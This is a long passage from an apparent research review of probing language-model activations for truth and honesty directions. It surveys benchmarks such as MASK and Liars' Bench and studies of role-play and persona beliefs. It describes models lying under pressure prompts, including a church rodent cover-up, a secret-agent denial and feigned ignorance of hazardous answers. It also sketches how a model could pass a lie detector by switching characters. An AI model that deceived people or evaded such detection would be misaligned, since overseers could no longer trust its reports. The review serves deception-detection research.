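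### The Othello precedent

Researchers found a relation easier to read from a network trained on the board game Othello than one of the properties that define the relation. Othello players take turns placing black or white discs, and each move flips any opposing discs that it encloses in a line. The network, OthelloGPT, is a small transformer, the same type of network as a large language model. Researchers trained it to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board position. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the board position from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly.

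In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from black, white or empty to mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player to move. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99%. Always guessing the most common state of each square gives about 62%. Nonlinear probes for black and white reached 98.7%. Linear probes for mine and yours were 91% accurate even in the earliest layer that Nanda and colleagues measured.

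About half the board is empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognized the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would get roughly 75%, which is the ceiling for black and white. A probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy early in the first layer, so the network does represent emptiness.

"Mine" is a relation between a disc and the player to move. If we write $c = +1$ for a black disc and $m = +1$ when it is black's turn, a disc is mine when $cm = +1$, just as an assertion is honest when $ab = +1$. If a network stored colour and turn on separate directions, no linear probe could read "mine". OthelloGPT represents "mine" directly, so linear probes can't read colour. The algebra allows either arrangement, because each of $c$, $m$ and $cm$ is the product of the other two. Similarly, we define honesty in terms of belief and assertion, but a network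 doesn't have to represent those two first and derive honesty from them.

OthelloGPT also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added vectors to the activations to flip a disc from one player to the other, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 achieved by an earlier nonlinear method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later work that found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head (the component that moves information between positions).

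One plausible reason the network represents the relation is that the rules of Othello are the same for both players when expressed in terms of "mine" and "yours". The relation is also easy to compute from a list of alternating moves, and Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. It is unclear whether comparing its assertions with its beliefs would be as useful to a language model. The precedent is also limited because the probes use separate directions for each of the 64 squares, so no single direction represents "this disc is mine" on every square. The equivalent for honesty would be a different direction for every claim, which would be of little use as a lie detector.

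### Exclusive-ors that nobody needs

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks set out to disprove a colleague's claim. The claim was roughly that if a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought this was very implausible, but found it true in every case tested.

The main experiment used plain statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and negated ones. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, ran them through a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and recorded the activation at the final full stop. Linear probes could read whether the speaker was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. They could also read XORs of these features, including the XOR of "Alice" and "not", with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.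 A probe that could read only the two separate features would get at most 75%, as in the four-case example.

Marks then shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned but keeps some of its basic statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, but probes for their XOR didn't beat the 75% baseline. The XOR directions seem to result from something the model learned, not just from having thousands of dimensions to search.

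In the discussion that followed, other researchers suggested that the XORs might be a side effect. A network with many features to compute may compute each one slightly differently depending on which others are present. For instance, an attention head that is carrying information about one feature may contribute less to another. If the difference is systematic, a probe can use it to recover the XOR. Another proposal was that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might need any of them. The finding may also be less general than it appeared. One researcher tried a similar experiment on a different model, using the names and the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got no more than 75% accuracy on the XOR.

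If Marks's finding holds for belief and assertion, it removes the objection that a relation can't be read from a single direction. A model that linearly represents both would usually also have a direction for whether they match, even if nothing in its training rewarded it for tracking honesty. But finding such a direction would then be less impressive, because a probe that perfectly distinguishes honest from dishonest assertions might be reading a by-product that plays as little role in the model's behaviour as "Alice XOR not". *The Truth Was Never Gone* makes this more plausible. It reports a direction that read truth perfectly but made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful when added to a Gemma model trained with rewards.

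The finding also makes one-sided training data more of a problem. Suppose the activation carries assertion with strength 1 and the product $ab$ with strength $k$, on perpendicular directions, and that the model believes every claim in the training set. Assertion and the product then always change together, so a standard probe learns a mixture of the two directions, with score $a + k^2 ab$. On claims the model believes are false, $b = -1$ and the score becomes

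$$a - k^2 a = (1 - k^2)\,a$$

If the product is weaker than assertion ($k < 1$), the score still follows assertion, so honest denials score below dishonest assertions and the AUROC is 0. If the two are equally strong, all the scores are tied and the AUROC is 0.5. The probe works only if the product is stronger. The activation contains a perfect honesty direction in all three cases, but training on one belief produces a probe that fails in two of them.

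Marks pointed out that if XORs were represented as strongly as simple features, this reasoning implies that any linear probe should fall to chance when a feature that was constant in training changes. Real probes often generalize much better than that. The usual reply is that simple features vary more strongly in the activations than their XORs do. *Compressed Computation* (2025) supports a version of this with a small artificial network, in which reading a single feature took weights of up to 4 and reading an XOR up to about 13. Researchers usually penalize large weights when fitting a probe, and this favors the single feature.

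This reply is reassuring for someone who wants to detect a simple feature, but it is a problem for honesty, where we want to detect the product and assertion is the distraction. The remedy is to train on claims that the model believes and claims that it disbelieves, with honest and dishonest responses to both, so that assertion alone no longer predicts the label.

### Truth as a comparison

Language models might compute the product, but there is better evidence that they compute a closely related quantity, the match between a sentence and what the model has learned about the world. Researchers usually call this match "truth".

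*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with classifiers that saw only the wording of each statement. The wording classifier was 49% accurate when trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested on Spanish–English translations. Marks and Tegmark's published probes were 97% accurate on the same test. Wording alone can't explain that result, so the probes must be using something that depends on the model's knowledge of what the words mean.

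Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied how this signal handles the word "not". Earlier probes that had learned truth from affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues ran about 45,000 statements through an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and approximated each activation at layer 12 as

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements with that topic and form. The truth label $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. True statements score higher than false ones on the general truth direction $t_G$, whether or not they contain "not". On the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, true statements score higher than false ones when they are affirmative and lower when they are negated.

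The product $\tau p$ has a simple meaning. It says whether the claim would be true without the "not".

| Statement | Is the underlying claim true? ($\tau p$) | Does the sentence affirm it? ($p$) | Is the statement true? ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | −1 | −1 | +1 |

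These are the four cases from the beginning of the section. If the model's beliefs about Paris are correct, the second column is its belief $b$ about the underlying claim, the third is the assertion $a$, and the last is their product. On this reading, $t_P$ encodes the belief and $t_G$ encodes whether the sentence agrees with it. If the sentence is the model's own assertion, a high score on $t_G$ means the model has said what it believes.

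In tests on topics left out of training, $t_G$ classified both affirmative and negated statements well. $t_P$ did well on affirmative statements but had almost zero accuracy on negated ones, as expected of a direction that tracks whether the claim was true before it was negated. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no third important direction. Bürger and colleagues also tested a detector based on $t_G$ on replies that the model generated in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs a sale and knows that the house has termites. The detector was 95% accurate on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

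That is encouraging, but these lies were about facts that the prompt supplied, so truth and belief coincided. The tests also can't rule out that $t_G$ is a mixture of narrower features that would diverge on other material, such as text in another language.

The relative importance of the two directions also changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 got an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, but this failure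 disappeared in the middle layers.

We would expect this order if the model first retrieves the fact and then combines it with the "not". Poulis and colleagues instead interpret the early signal as mostly a surface feature. The two readings may be compatible, since at that depth the model may represent little more than the fact that Paris and France go together. Their results also suggest that the comparison has limits, because truth became readable much later for arithmetic and for statements that required counting, and probes generalized poorly when judging a statement took several steps.

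In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) trained a direction on affirmative statements in a small Qwen model. Its AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where a general direction built from both types scored 0.954. Vicidomini then took pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, and extracted the leading axis of the differences between their activations without labeling which statements were negated. This axis had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. Zou and colleagues also extracted their honesty direction as the leading axis of a set of differences. On mixed data, this kind of method can find a direction for one of the things being compared instead of the result of the comparison.

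### How a network might learn the comparison

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models represent truth because false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps a model predict what comes next. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned were definitely false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

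In a toy version of this situation, each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Either both attributes are correct or both are random. To predict the second attribute well, the network has to determine whether the first is correct.

A transformer with one layer learned to compare a stated attribute with the one it had memorized for the subject by subtraction. It adds a representation of the memorized attribute and subtracts a representation of the stated one. The two largely cancel out if the attributes match, but both remain if they differ, which makes the activation longer. True statements therefore end up near zero with false ones scattered around them, which is the problem we met with degrees of belief. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no linear probe can separate true statements from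 false ones at this stage in their toy model.

The next step is normalization, a routine operation in transformers that rescales each activation to a standard length. They proved that true and false statements become linearly separable after it. For example, let the activation be $(1, a - b)$, where the first entry is the same for every example. The honest cases are both $(1, 0)$, and the two lies are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the honest cases at $(1, 0)$ but moves the lies to about $(0.45, 0.89)$ and $(0.45, -0.89)$. The first entry now shrinks as $a - b$ moves away from zero in either direction. It is 1 for honest cases and 0.45 for lies, so a single direction with a threshold of 0.7 classifies all four correctly.

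When 99% of the examples were true, a trained version of the network memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. When every example was true, the trained networks never developed a truth direction, presumably because it would not have been useful. Small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on English sentences also memorized the facts before truth became linearly readable.

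The evidence from a full-sized language model is less direct. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, false sentences earlier in the prompt made the correct answer to a later one less likely, by a factor of about 4.5 in one comparison. Adding a truth vector to the activations tended to make the correct answer more likely again. Both results fit the theory, but they don't show that the model computes truth by the toy network's method. Ravfogel and colleagues call the toy model a proof of concept and expect that other mechanisms can also produce truth directions.

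In this setting, the "true" attribute for a subject is the one that appears most often with it in training. If the training data had consistently paired France's capital with Lyon, "Paris" would have counted as false. The direction therefore tracks agreement with what the network has learned, which is closer to belief than to truth. A language model might likewise represent its misconceptions as true.

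But the comparison doesn't depend on who is speaking. Bürger and colleagues trained their directions on statements they supplied, and the toy network evaluates whatever attribute appears in its input. A user's mistake or a false line in a quoted document could score just as low as a lie by the model. A low score is a sign of dishonesty only when the model is making the assertion and its stored knowledge is what it believes.

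## Whose beliefs count when a model speaks in a role?

A language model normally says that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if a user asks it to speak as Aristotle, it will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Whether the Aristotle answer is dishonest depends on what the model believes while it plays the part, and on whether it is asserting anything. In the previous section's notation, role-play makes both the belief $b$ and the assertion $a$ uncertain, so it is unclear what their product should be.

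### Measuring belief with neutral questions

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a neutral question, one that doesn't pressure it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the French capital.

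Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples is about one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about it. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model reads every reply and records which answer the tested model committed to. An example counts as a lie if the neutral answers agree and the answer under pressure differs from them. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief, and if it dodges the question under pressure, they record an evasion. They count neither as a lie.

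This comparison does not use the true answer. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These trends would not have run in opposite directions if the test measured only knowledge.

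Ren and colleagues also labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. This tests how well the judging model classifies replies, but not whether neutral answers reveal beliefs. They also sent GPT-4o a follow-up message that removed the pressure and let it admit to lying. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive. The remaining cases are hard to interpret because the model may have stayed in its role.

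MASK's method can also miss lies, because it compares belief and statement on only one proposition per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example in which a model works for a church with a rodent infestation. When a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents, the model admits that they do, but makes up claims that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a pest-control firm is dealing with them. MASK's method labels the reply honest because the only proposition it checks is whether the staff knew about the rodents.

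### When a prompt changes the belief

MASK's labels depend on the assumption that a model keeps its neutral belief under pressure. Ren and colleagues therefore left out prompts that present supposed new evidence for a false claim. But Smith and colleagues argue that a prompt can change a model's belief even without offering evidence.

They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, stating that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Gemini then described itself as Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it stop. Getting it to stop took long interrogation with convincing evidence, or contrived prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards. After MASK's prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when it was told it could stop role-playing and asked to describe itself.

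MASK's method counts Gemini's statement "I am Qwen" as a lie, because Gemini gives a different answer when the prompt doesn't assign it an identity. But if the prompt changed what Gemini believes about itself, the statement is false but honest.

Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions. They think not, because the effect disappeared when the prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an instruction to pretend leaves room for the user to end the pretence, while a flat statement that the model is Qwen does not. The comparison with MASK is more persuasive, because MASK's prompts also assign identities flatly ("You are a secret service agent"), yet Gemini readily drops those identities. Smith and colleagues suggest that plausibility explains the difference, because the models they tested rated the Qwen prompts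 as much more believable than MASK's.

### When nobody is meant to be deceived

In one of MASK's scenarios, the model is a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been a security incident when the president arrives and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was. Along with the dialogue, it described itself snapping to attention, locking eyes with the president, and speaking in a steady voice.

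MASK labels the answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in this situation, since it seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. Actors and novelists knowingly say false things without trying to fool anyone, because their audience knows the story is made up. Ren and colleagues' own definition of lying requires an intention to make someone believe the falsehood. They tried to build that intention into the scenarios but did not test for it in each reply.

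Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see system prompts like MASK's in actual use. The larger and newer models found most of MASK's prompts unconvincing, and found prompts from real developers much more plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written a MASK prompt. But as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks, so its later scepticism doesn't prove that it knew it was acting when it responded to the scenario.

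The Qwen objection is about what the model believes, while the White House objection is about whether its reply is a sincere assertion. It is hard to tell which applies to a given reply. We can test for an ordinary belief by asking the same question in several ways and checking whether the answers agree, but a model that is keeping up a lie may also answer consistently. Researchers therefore have to infer its belief from other contexts, and they need some reason to think that the belief carries over, which is the assumption in dispute.

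### Two views of what a belief is

On a representational view, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that encodes it, such as a position along a truth direction. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. Smith and colleagues take Dennett's view. They think an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but is not necessary. MASK's measure is also behavioural, since it depends only on whether answers agree.

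Beliefs predict behaviour only in combination with goals. If we know that a dog wants food, we can infer where it believes the food is from where it looks. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, it also can't act except by producing more text, so if it contradicts itself, we have no separate action to indicate which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues think that models which use tools may be easier to interpret. For instance, if a coding agent reports a bug as fixed but keeps trying to fix it, that is some evidence that it doesn't believe its report.

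If belief is a pattern in behaviour, dishonesty may be one too, and its instances need not share an internal cause. Smith and colleagues call deception without such a shared cause tacit, and give the example of a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program need not represent them internally, because the search may produce each one separately.

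A more extreme case would be a lookup table that stored a language model's reply to every input. We might classify some replies as deceptive by comparing them with the table's other answers. But a classifier that examined the stored entries would presumably find no internal pattern common to the deceptive ones, so the table would produce dishonest behaviour without having an honesty direction.

The examples show that a direction isn't guaranteed to exist, but they aren't evidence that language models lack one. Smith and colleagues say that whether consistent mechanisms exist is an empirical question, and they don't consider the chess program's mechanism especially plausible for language models. They also describe a mostly consistent mechanism in the models of 2025, which reliably wrote out their plans in their visible reasoning when carrying out complicated deceptions. A monitor could use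 this by reading the text, without access to activations. A feature that responded to false statements regardless of who made them would also help detect lies, and the general truth direction from the previous section is a candidate.

A representational view of belief doesn't guarantee an honesty direction either, since a model might represent both a belief and an assertion without ever comparing them. If an experiment finds no such direction, someone who accepts the intentional stance can still call the model dishonest, because they judge it by its behaviour.

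### What a model represents as true while it plays Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used both truth probes and behaviour as evidence. They gave models 15 historical personas, 10 of them real people such as Darwin and 5 of them typical figures of an era. For each persona, they wrote 120 statements that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", and 120 on matching topics that the person would have rejected. All of these statements are false by modern standards, so a difference in results between the two sets can't come from their truth.

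The researchers induced the personas by writing system prompts that described the character, putting up to 32 biographical facts into the conversation, or fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character. They also used a more intensive method called Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's voice and worldview, and then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in many other settings.

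The models took on the personas convincingly. Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character when given only a system prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to see whether its beliefs had changed too, scaling them so that an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. They then ran behavioural tests. In one, they made the model state one of the persona's false beliefs and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked questions whose answers depended on the false belief, to see whether the model would reason from it. The table gives the results for training methods on Llama 3.3 70B.

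| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row uses different claims from the other rows. Its truth score covers statements such as denials of historical atrocities, while its behavioural results also cover other topics, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

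Ordinary fine-tuning made the model talk like Darwin without making it represent his mistakes as true. After training, these false beliefs had a truth score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims the persona would also have accepted. The model defended those true claims 64.9% of the time. It defended the false ones at a low rate, but not simply because it dropped the persona, since it often stayed in character when it gave up a false claim. System prompts and biographical facts also had little effect on the truth scores.

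However, the personas did have some effect. For all 15 personas, with both system prompts and ordinary fine-tuning, falsehoods the person would have believed had higher truth scores than matched falsehoods the person would have rejected. But neither method noticeably lowered the scores of modern truths the person would have denied.

Open Character Training did lower those scores on Llama, and made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This looks more like a partial change of belief. The training also rotated the truth direction. The retrained probe's cosine similarity with the original averaged 0.40, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. The drop for modern truths appeared on the retrained probe but not on the original one, so researchers who kept using a direction found before the training would have missed part of the change.

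Open Character Training and emergent misalignment led to similar rates of defending false claims, although the truth scores rose much less after character training. The two views of belief could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model. Across individual statements, probe scores and behaviour were only weakly correlated. The fine-tuned models defended about 7% of statements with probe scores one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

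Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements and acknowledge that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. They did rule out the possibility that the truth probe just detects what the persona would say. A direction that separated the persona's false beliefs from the matched controls was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). They placed the statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the probes mainly measured how the model represented someone else's statements. The results were similar when they scored the statements as the model's own words.

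### Truth directions that shift during a conversation

A longer conversation can have a larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They attached both possible answers to every question and trained a probe to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. They then summarized the probe's performance with a margin,

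$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 for the question about sound, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means that the direction tends to rank the answers backwards.

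Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After this instruction and two examples, the margin became negative. The probe may have learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is usually also the factual one. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that ranked factual answers higher in both cases.

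Even the new direction reversed in some role-play. The researchers gave Gemma two existing conversations as though it had taken part in them, one about whether it was conscious and one in which the assistant promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as those about science, but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. The chakra conversation is the less ambiguous example, because the consciousness one counts the denial of subjective experience as the factual answer, which is open to dispute.

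Gemma showed similar changes when it wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the sides took turns. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes may come from the model taking on a role that the conversation suggests.

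It isn't clear how to reconcile this with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompted personas hardly change truth scores. The two teams used different models, which may partly explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Lampinen and colleagues' conversations already contained the assistant's claims about the subject, while Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts mainly described the character. A model may be more likely to treat something as true if it appears to have said it already.

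Earlier experiments on smaller models give this explanation some support. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how truth probes respond to preceding sentences. If the text says that four children are playing in water, for example, the score for "the children are wet" should rise, and it usually did. They also compared versions of the OLMo model with and without training to follow instructions. In its later layers, the instruction-trained version relied more on whether the text affirmed or denied the preceding sentence. They suggest that this training makes models more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with the model's own assessment.

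The direction also seems to affect the model's inferences. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activation for a preceding sentence towards "false", the truth scores of statements that followed from it fell by up to about 10 percentage points. But for probes trained on statements without context, an unrelated sentence, or even one scrambled into random characters, often shifted the score about as much as a relevant sentence. Training with context reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. A changed score is therefore weak evidence of a changed belief unless researchers also show that irrelevant text doesn't change it.

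These shifts matter for honesty because a model that compares its assertions with its beliefs may compare them with whatever it currently represents as true. If the chakra conversation changes that representation, the comparison could show no mismatch when the assistant calls itself a god. A signal that tracks mismatches could then work correctly and still miss a statement that contradicts what the model says in every ordinary conversation.

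### The assistant's belief or the character's

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, compares a language model to an author who has learned from a vast amount of text to write many characters. Later training refines one of these, a helpful AI called the Assistant, and users mainly talk to this character. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to characters, even if it is risky to attribute them to the network that produces them. They are unsure how completely this picture explains the behaviour of AI systems.

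If they are right, a model can have a default belief, the one it consistently states as the Assistant, while the character it is playing has a different one. The model can be close to expressing both at the same time. *The Assistant Axis* describes a case in which Llama 3.3 70B was asked, while playing an engineer, whether it was a large language model.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a model, asked whether it was a language model, answered that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When the researchers steered its activations away from the Assistant persona, it denied being a language model.

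Marks and colleagues also show how a system could deceive people even though none of its characters lies. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who knows the results and pretends not to. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone asks about those Olympics. In the second case no character lies, because Bob is the one answering and he sincerely doesn't know the results.

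A direction that tracked whether each answer matched the active character's belief would show a mismatch when Alice lies, but not when Bob answers. To detect the deception in Bob's case, it would have to track whether the answer matched what Alice knows, or respond to the switch itself. The detective who took a pill to believe the Earth was flat passed a lie detector test in much the same way.

The table applies both standards to outputs from this section, treating each as an assertion.

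| Output | Honest by the default belief? | Honest by the active character's belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle: "The Sun orbits the Earth" | No | Yes |
| Aristotle: "The Earth orbits the Sun" | Yes | No |
| Gemini, told that it is Qwen: "I am Qwen" | No | Yes |
| Bob: "I don't know who won in 2024" | No | Yes |
| Secret agent: "Everything is secure" | No | No |

In the last row, the standards agree because the agent and the Assistant have the same information about the incident. Choosing a standard therefore doesn't settle whether the agent's reply is a lie or fiction.

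We can state the disagreement exactly for claims that the model either asserts or denies. Let $b_D$ be the default belief and $b_P$ the active character's belief, each $+1$ or $-1$ as before. The honesty labels are $ab_D$ and $ab_P$, and their product is

$$(ab_D)(ab_P) = a^2\, b_D b_P = b_D b_P$$

because $a^2$ is always 1. The labels agree exactly when the beliefs agree, whatever the model asserts. If the beliefs differ on 20% of a dataset, a probe that is perfect by one standard will be only 80% accurate by the other. On a dataset made up entirely of Aristotle's mistakes, with some answers in character and some not, its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0. Nothing about the model or the direction would have changed.

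We naturally judge whether a character in a story is lying by what that character believes. But the beliefs of whichever character the model is playing are a poor standard for a lie detector, since the model could pass by switching to a character who doesn't know the answer. They are also hard to measure, because a character who is lying may keep lying when researchers ask what it believes.

The default belief avoids both problems, because researchers can measure it outside the role and it doesn't change when the model switches characters. It is also closer to what matters to someone who relies on an AI assistant for information. However, this standard makes a model that openly plays Aristotle at a user's request look dishonest, although the user isn't misled. Researchers who adopt it should therefore exclude open role-play or label it separately. They also need evidence that the prompt they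 use to induce a lie hasn't changed the belief itself, which is one reason to build test models whose beliefs they can verify.

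## Can a direction tell a lie from the same sentence said honestly?

Suppose a model replies "I do not know the answer" to two questions but knows the answer to one of them. Only that reply is a lie. A detector that responds only to wording can't tell the two replies apart, so identical replies are a demanding test for a proposed honesty direction. The direction can pass only if the activations over the reply carry information about the model's beliefs that isn't in the wording.

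### Belief and answer at different depths

The first evidence of this kind came in 2023, when Campbell, Ren and Guo asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whether simple statements were true or false (*Localizing Lying in Llama*). They kept only statements that a much smaller Llama model had judged correctly and confidently, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance. The model's accuracy was above 95% with honest prompts and often below 5% with the most effective lying prompts.

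They then trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict whether a statement was true. Under an honest prompt, the model's coming answer matches the truth, so a probe could learn either one, but under a lying prompt the two are opposites. When Campbell and colleagues moved the probes from one prompt to the other, many from the early and middle layers kept their accuracy, at up to 90%, so they were detecting the truth of the statement. After about layer 23, many probes dropped to as little as 10% accuracy, as we would expect if they were detecting the coming answer. The model seems to represent its belief $b$ in earlier layers and its assertion $a$ in later ones.

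Campbell and colleagues also copied attention outputs from an honest run into a lying run. Copying all of layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying just 46 heads, under 1% of the total, raised it to 83% on the scientific facts they had used to choose the heads. On statements about inventions, the share reached only 40%, compared with 81% for the honest model. The experiment shows where the answer reverses, but it isn't evidence of a mechanism that controls honesty, because the copied outputs may have carried the correct answer.

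*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same reversal in two smaller models. Deceptive instructions cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and Long and colleagues infer that the model still represents the truth and reverses only the choice of answer in later layers. However, they trained a separate probe for each instruction. Within one instruction, the truth and the instructed answer are either identical or exact opposites, so a linear probe for one also predicts the other, with its sign flipped if they are opposites. We need a transfer test like Campbell and colleagues' to tell the two apart.

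Their other measurement is closer to a signal of mismatch between the model's belief and its statement. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's average internal features under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close together, while the deceptive average moved sharply away from them around layers 10 to 15 of Llama. Every statement in the deceptive condition called for a lie, so a signal that the model was contradicting its belief would cause a shift like this, but so would the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt.

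A truth probe's score may follow the model's answer even when the model hasn't been told to lie. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes conversations with scripted user turns in which a fixed truth probe's score on Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer the model kept. Researchers therefore can't assume that a probe trained on true and false statements measures belief in every setting.

### Denying knowledge

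In those true-or-false experiments, lies and honest answers about the same statement used different words. A 2025 dataset by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues allows a stricter comparison. It is part of Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open-weight models. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief.

The harm-pressure knowledge report dataset contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. The prompt asks the model to say only whether it knows the answer. In a typical lie, the model denies knowing an answer that it gave correctly in other circumstances. A second language model reading the transcript can't detect such a lie, because nothing in the text reveals what the first model knows.

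Llama 3.3 70B produced 139 lies and 2,000 honest replies. It denied knowledge in 125 of the lies but only 135 of the honest replies, so flagging every denial as a lie would give an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. This rule cannot separate the 125 dishonest denials from the 135 honest ones, although its AUROC alone could suggest a good lie detector.

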